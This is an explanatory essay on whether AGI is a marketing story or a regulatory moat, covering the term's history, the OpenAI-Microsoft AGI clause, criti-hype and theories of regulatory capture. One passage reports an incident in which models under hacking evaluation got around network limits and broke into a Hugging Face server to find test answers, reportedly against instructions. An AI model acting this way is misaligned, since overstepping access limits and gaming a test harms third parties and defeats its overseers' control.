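# Is artificial general intelligence a marketing story or a regulatory moat? The critics' case and the strongest replies

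## What the critics claim and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, though its exact definition is disputed. Several companies say they are building such a system, and some of their leaders also warn that it could be dangerous. Critics say both the promises and the warnings serve the companies. For example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, shared an essay in which he described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist then serving as the White House's AI "czar", replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks also held the company chiefly responsible for a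 "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Their best-known products run on language models. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the next token, given the text so far. A token is a word or part of a word. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris". The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

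The other terms come from the economics of regulation. An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. A regulatory moat is a barrier to newcomers created by rules that incumbents can meet more easily. The conservative columnist Ann Coulter gives the standard reason in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* (2026): large corporations can absorb the fixed cost of complying with a rule, but the same cost is often "an insuperable barrier" for new entrants.

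Regulatory capture means steering a regulator or a law towards the interests of the industry it is supposed to govern. In *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026), Erick Erickson, another conservative commentator, describes it as a company taking control of the enforcers when it cannot repeal a law. His example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former US airline regulator, which in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major airline on the main routes). Capture concerns how a rule comes to be written or enforced, while a moat is the rule's effect on competition. Either can exist without the other. For example, legislators can write a rule that only rich firms can afford to follow, even if nobody lobbied them.

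### An old idea with a newer name

The idea of AGI is much older than the companies that now promote it, which suggests that it is not purely an invention of their marketing. The mathematician Alan Turing closed *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the hope that "machines will eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". He replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test that did not require a definition of thinking. In the test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

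Fifteen years later another British mathematician, I. J. Good, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the passage. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the statement that human survival depends on building one early. Good also guessed there that the machine would use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's language models are artificial neural networks.

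The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, wrote in 1997. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates the phrase to the middle of the twentieth century, but only the idea is that old. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people at tasks ranging from running a mine to planning a battle. Gubrud had no such system to sell. He was warning that general AI and molecular manufacturing could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to control, and he wanted arms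 control treaties in place beforehand.

Around 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book about AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did the most to spread the term, but in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* he admits that he did not love it. He points out that no real system will ever be totally general and that "intelligence" is poorly defined, so he concedes part of the critics' case about the term's vagueness.

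Goertzel also conceded to Muehlhauser, in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that when he began promoting the subject, "a main goal" was to make it easier to attract funds and volunteers to his own projects. From 2005 his colleague Bruce Klein tried to recruit investors, struggled, and concluded that they should first raise the profile of AGI in general. That led to a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008. Fundraising was therefore a motive almost from the start, but the label did little to attract money in those years. Goertzel found that many researchers were privately interested in AGI but kept quiet because they feared for their reputations.

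The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, dates the revival of interest in AGI to the 2010s, when firms such as OpenAI took up the term, first as shorthand for machine intelligence that would rival and then surpass our own, and later as a central part of their marketing. In one small example of the later use, OpenAI's head of sales named her team the "AGI Sherpas", as Fortune (August 2025) reported. The companies inherited both the idea and the name, but the idea's age doesn't settle whether they have exploited them.

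### Four claims inside one charge

People who call AGI a marketing story or a moat often run several arguments together. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the charge, sorts it by companies' alleged motives in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026): to make their products look powerful, to distract the public from present harms, or to have their competitors regulated away. This list is useful but incomplete, because two of the most common arguments are about how the technology works and what a word means, not about motive. If we add those two and, for now, treat distraction as a variant rather than a separate claim, there are four claims.

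The sales claim is that companies talk about AGI because the term brings in investors and customers. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan."

The moat claim is that warnings about powerful AI justify rules that burden newcomers more than incumbents, such as the licences for advanced models that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate in 2023. Sacks and Coulter attack fear of AI in general, and their argument requires only that lawmakers believe a product is dangerous, whether or not anyone calls it "AGI".

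The guessing claim is that we should not expect AGI because language models only make probabilistic guesses about text. The definition claim is that there is nothing to discuss because nobody can say what AGI is.

| Claim | Subject | What follows if it is true | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: the term attracts money and customers | Motives and effects | A company's word about AGI is weak evidence on its own | Whether AGI is coming |
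| Moat: the warnings justify rules that burden newcomers | Motives and effects | Lawmakers should check what such rules do to competition | Whether the dangers are real |
| Guessing: language models only predict text | Technology | Language models alone will not become AGI | Whether other methods will, and what existing models can do |
| Definition: nobody can define AGI | Language | "Is this AGI?" has no agreed answer | What any particular system can do |

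The sales and moat claims can both be true while AGI is on its way. A company that was close to building it would tell investors so, and they would invest for that reason. It might also welcome strict rules, partly out of fear of the technology and partly because it could afford to comply. One of Coulter's own examples shows that a company's motive for backing regulation is separate from whether the danger is real. By her account, Philip Morris lobbied heavily for a US tobacco law that banned billboards, free samples and branded merchandise, which a new cigarette brand would need. Even if she is right that the company wanted to protect its half of the market, cigarettes still cause cancer.

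Some critics make this distinction themselves. The online essay *AGI Hype* describes the industry's talk of AGI as a marketing strategy, a fundraising tool and a "policy red herring", but expressly takes no position on whether or when AGI will arrive. A reader replied that even if AGI predictions mostly work as hype, that "doesn't change my prediction" that AGI is imminent. The author did not dispute this and asked only that policymakers weigh research from across the field before relying on what the companies tell them.

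The sales and moat claims can also both be false even if AGI is far off. Goertzel's circle in 2005 is close to a real example. Talk of AGI was not winning over investors, nobody was drafting rules for it, and nobody was about to build it. People with nothing to gain can be sincere and still be wrong about a technology for decades, so showing that they are sincere does not make their forecast more accurate.

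Still, the truth of one claim can change how much another matters. If the guessing claim is right, a costly safety rule written with AGI in mind protects the public from very little, and its main effect may be to create a moat. If AGI is near and dangerous, some loss of competition might be justified. If company leaders privately accepted the guessing claim while promising AGI to investors, they would be deceiving them. The guessing and definition claims are also in tension, because a critic who says that language models will never reach AGI needs at least a rough idea of what AGI is.

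### Who makes which claim

Critics often make the sales, guessing and definition claims together. In *The Myth of AGI*, for example, sociologist Hanna and linguist Bender (2025) call AGI a vague term that helps technology executives collect billions. They also argue that promises of AGI help motivate limits on regulation, including the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives passed in 2025. *AGI Hype* similarly argues that attention to existential danger distracts lawmakers from intellectual property, algorithmic transparency and the concentration of power.

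This is the distraction variant, and it is in tension with the moat claim. Sacks blamed Anthropic's warnings for too much regulation, while these critics blame talk of AGI for too little. Both could be right about different rules, since a company might welcome strict duties on training very large models but resist any on copyright. But if a critic counts every new rule as proof of a moat and every missing rule as proof of distraction, no outcome could count against the critic's theory.

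The moat claim has the most varied supporters. Coulter wants less regulation and credits Silicon Valley's record of invention to a lack of regulation. Sacks objected to state laws both as an official and as a professional investor. Other critics took up the claim in 2026, when AI companies asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. Such an exemption lets competitors make agreements that competition law would otherwise forbid. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Erickson, in The Patriot Post's version of his column, told the companies to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

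Writers who want more government involvement make much the same criticisms of the companies but reach the opposite conclusion about the state. The antitrust writers Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a ruse, yet they propose a structure that would let AI safety talks go ahead. Timothy Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), calls President Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is necessary, but he is just as unwilling to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A legislator can therefore learn little about what to do next from the critics' agreement that a moat is being built.

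The strong form of the guessing claim is that predicting text can never amount to general intelligence, and the weaker form is that making today's language models bigger will not be enough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the weaker claim when he said that AI would not reach human level "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). Fortune (March 2025) reported his remark alongside a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Gizmodo reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus also says "pure scaling" will not lead to AGI. None of these statements rules out AGI by some other route, and the two from early 2025 are about the prospects of models that newer ones have since overtaken. Some sceptics also work in the industry themselves;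 Alexander notes that LeCun now runs his own $3 billion AI company.

Almost all critics who find the term "AGI" useless still think there is something to discuss. Gopnik comes closest to an exception, since she denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people, but she holds that different problems call for different abilities, and one can test a machine for those. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, in an essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and they expect AI's effects to depend on how it spreads over the long term. The policy researcher Helen Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was already general in a meaningful way without being human-level in most ways. She proposes finding better words for what people are trying to talk about.

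## How talk of AGI attracts money and customers

A company that says it is building AGI is asking investors to fund a product that does not yet exist. Critics give four reasons why investors agree. The goal is so broad and loosely defined that almost anyone can find something in it to want. The possible return has no obvious limit, so even a small chance of success can justify a high price. The company needs the money years before it makes any profit, and if the product is late, the company can move the deadline.

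OpenAI's charter defines its goal of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which covers most of the economy without naming a product. Hanna and Bender point out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, admits he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* why vagueness helps a seller, using insulin as a contrast. A company that promises insulin either delivers a drug that works or fails publicly, while promoters of a general technology can switch to another application after a disappointment and keep making the same promise. Belsunces Gonçalves calls this "deep hype", meaning promises to transform civilisation that are set too far in the future for anyone to check now.

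People can also invoke a goal this large to win arguments about unrelated subjects. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because those who invoke it can rank it above every other aim. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres, arguing that people will not coordinate to stop climate change, so AGI is the best hope of solving it. AI Now argues that people who sold earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the fixes would work, while promoters of AGI do not explain how it would produce the promised result.

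The missing ceiling matters because venture funds expect most of their investments to fail and rely on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest. Suppose an investor thinks a company has a 2 percent chance of becoming worth $10 trillion. That chance alone is worth $200 billion, before allowing for costs or the wait. Nobody knows how much a machine that could do most human work would earn, so an enthusiast can always defend a higher price by assuming a larger payoff, even if the probability stays tiny. OpenAI did cap its investors' returns from 2019, at 100 times what they put in, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025.

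OpenAI warned its backers about the long wait for profits. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the operating agreement of its for-profit arm advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation" because it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. Many invested anyway. In April 2025 the company raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which Belsunces Gonçalves describes as the largest funding round by a private technology start-up. At the time OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

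AI Now thinks developers have to keep promising AGI because they improve their models by using more data and computing power. A developer that stops spending falls behind, and the belief that AGI is always close keeps the money coming. The institute compares this to the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars of public money in the 1980s on general advances in AI and failed to meet its own goals. The comparison shows that governments can pay for a grand promise that isn't fulfilled. It is less useful for predicting what will happen to today's developers, because they have very large revenues and the programme sold almost nothing to the public.

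Some of the money also has a simpler explanation, which is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are both investors in Anthropic and its suppliers. *The Superintelligence Racket*, published by In These Times, reports, citing Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing power, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, through the mid-2030s. A cloud company that invests in an AI developer is partly financing its own customer, and it can profit from the arrangement even if it doesn't believe the claims about AGI.

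The weakest part of the critics' account is the claim that AGI timelines shift with funding cycles and competitive pressure. Belsunces Gonçalves makes this claim and lists forecasts to support it. In 2011 DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. In September 2024 Altman put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or well into the 2040s. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in June 2025 that it would begin to happen in 2030.

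These forecasts differ, and some have margins so wide that they could hardly fail. But the list doesn't show anyone pushing back a date as it approached, as they would with a moving deadline. Legg's date is still in the future. The idea of deep hype also has a problem. Neither an honest nor a dishonest promise about a distant technology can be verified before its due date, so the label could apply to either.

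### The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is the best evidence of what AGI meant to an actual investor. It supports the claim that talk of AGI is a sales pitch less strongly than critics suggest, because for most of the agreement's life, Microsoft stood to lose its rights once AGI was reached.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' public statements. In July 2019, when Microsoft made its first investment, OpenAI said it needed a great deal of money for computing power and would raise some of it by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Any AGI system was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). IP (intellectual property) here covers the models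 and the methods for making them.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to trial testimony reported by Quartz (2026). Each investment gave Microsoft more to lose if OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI, a loosely defined term.

An unpublished 2023 agreement between the companies tied the definition of AGI to profit. The news site The Information reported its terms in December 2024 from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under those terms, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this requirement as an addition to the charter's test of outperforming people at most valuable work.

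Critics often quote the $100 billion figure. AI Now cites it as an example of "straightforwardly commercial logic", and Hanna and Bender remark that it is much better defined than the other meanings of AGI. It would be an absurd measure of intelligence, since Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising. But it makes good sense as protection for an investor, because it stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI and cutting off its backers before it could pay them. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a similar target, a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). The test therefore shows what Microsoft wanted from the deal, but very little about how either company understood intelligence.

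By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft were fighting over the clause. OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get* reports that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft was trying hard to keep its access to whatever came next. In February its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said on a podcast that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "just nonsensical benchmark hacking". Futurism reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare AGI in bad faith, in which case Microsoft could have sued. In this dispute, talk of imminent AGI threatened OpenAI's largest backer rather than serving as a pitch to it, and gave Microsoft good reason to play AGI down.

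The companies settled on new terms in October 2025, set out by OpenAI (2025). OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would now have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models built after AGI. A verified declaration would still have ended three things:

- OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft;
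- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its position as the only cloud through which developers could reach OpenAI's models;
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI without OpenAI, and held about 27 percent of the restructured OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion. Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI's former power to decide alone whether AGI had been reached had looked like possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and the panel removed most of it.

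In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, Microsoft (2026) said that the October terms had not changed. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced a substantially amended agreement, under which its licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will continue to pay a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both read those words as the end of the AGI clause.

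Microsoft's accounts support the critics' point that an early backer can make large gains from expectations years before the business makes a profit, and even if AGI never arrives. A Microsoft executive testified in May 2026 that the company had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue through its relationship with OpenAI, less than the roughly $13 billion it had invested. Most of Microsoft's gain came from the rising price of its stake, which other investors' high expectations for OpenAI had pushed up.

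### How a warning can sell

Promises of cures and abundance might appeal to investors, but a company's warning that its product could kill everyone has less obvious appeal. Critics explain such warnings with the idea of criti-hype, a term coined in 2021 by Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A critic who warns that a product will be terrifyingly powerful accepts the seller's account of its power and passes it on to people who would not have believed an advertisement.

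The term came back into use in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. On 16 September, the socialist magazine Jacobin published the British writer Richard Seymour's essay *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). According to its opening summary, when insiders say their products could end humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment.

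In *The extinction pitch*, the version republished two days later, Seymour (2026) has no doubt that the employees Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, although he had dismissed AI risk as "a PR game" in a post on X the same month. He argues that criti-hype relies on a confusion about goals. Researchers find it convenient to describe a model as having a goal, as one might say that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees. Then, according to Seymour, they start to treat the goal as a real cause inside the machine, one that could produce further goals such as self-preservation. The danger also justifies the business, since people who consider themselves responsible can argue that they must build the technology before someone worse does.

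Seymour's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The models got around the limits on their network access and hacked a server belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that the answers to their test were there. Seymour argues that the models did not go rogue, because they were built for hacking and did as instructed. Customers also want models that are good at hacking, and he suspects that OpenAI did not mind the publicity.

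Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), a reply that Jacobin published the day after Seymour's essay, gives a different account of the same incident, in which the models went online despite explicit instructions not to. If that is right, Seymour's "did as instructed" applies only to the task, not to the restrictions. His commercial point still holds, because a buyer of security software learns something useful about a model from a story that it can break into a well-run company's servers, whether or not its behaviour alarmed its makers.

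The argument is less convincing when the warning concerns extinction. Seymour correctly observes that apocalyptic talk has not hurt the companies' valuations, and gives Anthropic's as $965 billion. But criti-hype is supposed to raise a company's value, and there is another explanation for why these warnings don't lower it. Investors have little financial reason to mark down a share because of the risk of human extinction, since no other investment would pay out in that case either. The price mainly reflects the futures in which people survive and the company does well.

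The companies' warnings have also backfired as advertising, because they have persuaded some legislators to try to outlaw the product. Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime.

The antitrust writer Matt Stoller makes a harsher accusation than Seymour, who sees sincere people whose beliefs happen to help their employers. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, first published on 11 September, Stoller (2026) wrote that executives at the top AI companies had "engineered a slow-motion panic" over the previous month. He pointed out that Anthropic was likely to sell shares to the public within six weeks at a valuation of several trillion dollars, which would make many of the people issuing the warnings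 very rich. He added that the companies were probably unprofitable and faced competition from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stoller concedes that the technology is improving and that some dangerous things have happened.

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November at a valuation of about $2 trillion, in what In These Times calls the largest initial public offering in history. The prospectus has 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors, and warns that AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Alberto Toscano, who wrote the In These Times article, thinks the industry fits the sociologist Charles Tilly's description of a racketeer, someone who creates a threat and then charges for protection from it.

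The date and the prospectus are weak evidence of motive. US securities law requires a company selling shares to describe the main risks of investing in it, and the company can be sued for leaving one out. Anthropic's own staff had already talked publicly about extinction, so its lawyers would have wanted the warning in the prospectus regardless of how they thought it would affect the share price.

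The timing would be stronger evidence if the warnings had been unusual. Anthropic has issued them throughout its existence, and The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that the company is known for them and that OpenAI regularly issues them too. A company that warns all year round will have warned shortly before any given event. OpenAI's behaviour also fits the accusation badly, because Altman called an OpenAI share offering "ill-advised" for the time being in the middle of the supposed sales campaign. Stoller expected a valuation of several trillion dollars when the panic had barely begun, so the eventual $2 trillion is not evidence that the panic raised the price.

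In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger called the idea that extinction warnings are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", since the concerns are decades older than the companies. But he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. A warning can begin as an honest belief and later be used in a sales pitch, and in that case the question of whether it was marketing has no single answer.

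The critics offer much less evidence that talk of AGI attracts customers than that it attracts investors. AI Now argues that stories about existential risk increase the use of AI through a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. The institute may be right, but it gives no measurements. Unlike someone buying shares in a future AGI, a firm deciding whether to pay for a coding assistant can try it for a week first.

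### Whether warnings distract the public

A warning could serve the industry without selling anything if it distracted people from present harms. Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London who once advised Tony Blair, makes this case in *The AI distraction machine* (August 2026). He begins with a contradiction in the companies' position. Their leaders must say that AI will transform the world to raise capital, but if they are even partly right, private companies are hardly the best organizations to be in charge of it.

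Mulgan thinks the leaders escape this contradiction with seven moves, which he labels distract, amplify, mystify, feint, co-opt, threaten and block. They fund ethics centres and voluntary testing as alternatives to legislation. They talk about extinction, which leaves less room in the news for facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright. They describe AGI in magical terms, as Altman did with "magic intelligence in the sky". They also ask for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private, place allies in government, threaten to take investment elsewhere, and prevent the creation of any institution strong enough to stand up to them. Mulgan counts around 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington and estimates that the industry spent more than $40 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

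These numbers show that the industry lobbies heavily, but lobbyists can block a bill without warning that AI could end the world. Mulgan's main evidence for the claim about extinction is a series of open letters that led to no action, the first from a 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico. The passage he quotes from that letter calls for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" and does not mention extinction.

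Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on the public in three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They published the results in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a hypothesis to suit the data. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias and misinformation, or emphasised its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried participants were about different kinds of risk.

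Catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which is evidence against the claim that extinction stories distract from present harms. In every experiment, people worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

This is good evidence against the idea that worrying more about one danger leaves people less worried about others. It doesn't refute everything Mulgan says. The participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, while Mulgan is writing about years of coverage. He is also concerned with journalists and politicians, whose time is limited. A parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on facial recognition. To test that, researchers would have to look at hearings, bills and news coverage over time. Mulgan himself says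 the strategy did not work in China, which kept adding AI laws throughout the decade, or in the European Union, which passed its AI Act.

### What the sales claim predicts

AI companies began to drop the term AGI while they were raising more money than ever, which one would not expect if they used it because it brings in money. Amodei said in 2024 that he preferred "powerful AI". Schmidt said in April 2025 that AGI would arrive within three to five years, but by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. That same month, Fortune reported that Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term". In April 2026 the term was dropped from OpenAI's most important contract.

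Spending still rose. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the combined capital spending of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at about $410 billion for 2025 and expected it to reach $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77 percent.

So, at least by then, the money did not depend on the word itself. Defenders of the sales claim can answer that the companies only changed the label. Meta named its new research group Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and "superintelligence" implies more than "AGI" did. Hanna and Bender had described a similar change earlier, in which "AGI" replaced "AI" after marketers overused a term that had once inspired awe. This answer is plausible, but it broadens the claim from one word to any promise of very powerful machines. It also makes the claim harder to test, because critics can now count both keeping the word and dropping it as salesmanship.

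OpenAI also had a more practical reason for caution. While the clause was in force, reaching AGI would have had contractual consequences worth billions of dollars, and executives are usually careful when they discuss such matters. By 2026, the leading developers also no longer had to rely on the distant promise of AGI, because customers were paying them large sums for existing products.

Forecasts could provide a better test. Sellers gain by exaggerating, so if company leaders' predictions were mainly sales talk, progress should have fallen well short of them. At least one prediction failed this way. The AI Now Institute cites an April 2024 report that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, expected AI to be smarter than any human around the end of 2025. No such AI existed by then.

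One wrong forecast is not enough to show that company leaders routinely exaggerate. A fair test would compare the accuracy of all their dated forecasts with that of forecasts from people with no money at stake. If both groups were too optimistic by about the same amount, salesmanship would be a poor explanation for the leaders' errors.

Such a test would also need a good measure of progress. Revenue is a poor measure of whether a product was oversold, because successful overselling also produces revenue. AI Now objects to tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, because answering closed questions with clear answers is little evidence that a system can cure cancer. Most importantly, nobody can score a forecast until it has a definite outcome and a date that has passed. Altman's "few thousand days" has neither, and the critics complain most about promises of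 that sort.

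## How regulation can shut out new competitors

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The moat claim depends on this idea, which economists worked out between 1971 and 1983. Their theories hold only under certain conditions, and the AI industry meets some of these much better than others.

### Why a firm might want to be regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. US oil import quotas, for example, cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, although the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. Stigler argued that the industry preferred quotas because refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm it attracted. He therefore predicted that any industry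 with enough political power would try to control entry. In long-distance trucking, one of his examples, the number of federally licensed carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

Rules that shut out competitors survive in a democracy because their costs are spread thinly. If a quota costs each household a few dollars, nobody has much reason to study it, let alone fight it, while the firms that gain millions will supply politicians with money and votes. But the firms must be able to organise, and they do better when their opponents can't. Regulators must also be able to police entry. Stigler thought, for example, that nobody could enforce a limit on the number of domestic servants, and that regulating only part of a market fails because buyers switch to the unregulated part.

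Frontier developers are few enough to organise easily, but they face organised opponents, including venture capital firms and companies that release open-weight models. Customers can also download Chinese models, so American rules that kept out new developers would leave much of the market open to competition unless the government restricted foreign models too.

Stigler's own evidence in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" was mixed. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it had more members and more of them lived in cities. He tested this on 11 occupations, from barbers to lawyers, but admitted that the results were "not robust", since more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Although people now associate the idea of "regulatory capture" with Stigler, he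 never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation for why the public often supports such rules. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly ones. He compared this to laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for them because they object to drinking, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition. Regulators are content too, because a simple ban is easy to enforce.

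The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. The frontier developers would then be the bootleggers. The theory applies when there is a real public concern and a group profits from the law that addresses it. This can happen even if the two groups never conspire and the Baptists are right about alcohol. The comparison is imperfect because frontier developers would have to obey the rules they asked for, whereas bootleggers ignore the laws restricting alcohol sales.

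Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm gains from a cost that it also has to bear. Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small rivals that follow it. If something makes each extra unit more expensive for the rivals to produce, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm is sure to gain if the price at which it can sell its old output rises by more than its own average cost. For a small change that leaves demand unaffected, the rise in price is:

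rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + D ÷ ((1 − s) × R))

Here *s* is the dominant firm's market share. If the price rises by 1 percent, customers cut their purchases by *D* percent and rivals expand their output by *R* percent.

Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, *D* is 1 and *R* is 2. If a rule adds $1 to the rivals' cost of producing each extra unit, the price rises by 50 cents, so the dominant firm gains if its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers are more sensitive to price, so that *D* is 3, the price rises by only 25 cents and the rule is less likely to benefit the firm.

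Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than a price war, because the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first and can profit even if its rivals stay in business. They suggested that a compulsory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. If other barriers protect an industry from newcomers, a rule that raises everyone's costs can raise the whole industry's profits.

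This formula does not cover many of the duties that lawmakers might place on AI developers. A company pays for a safety plan or a model test once per model or once per year, however many customers it has. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, but it can still reduce competition by leading small firms to leave the market or never enter it.

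### The burden of a fixed cost

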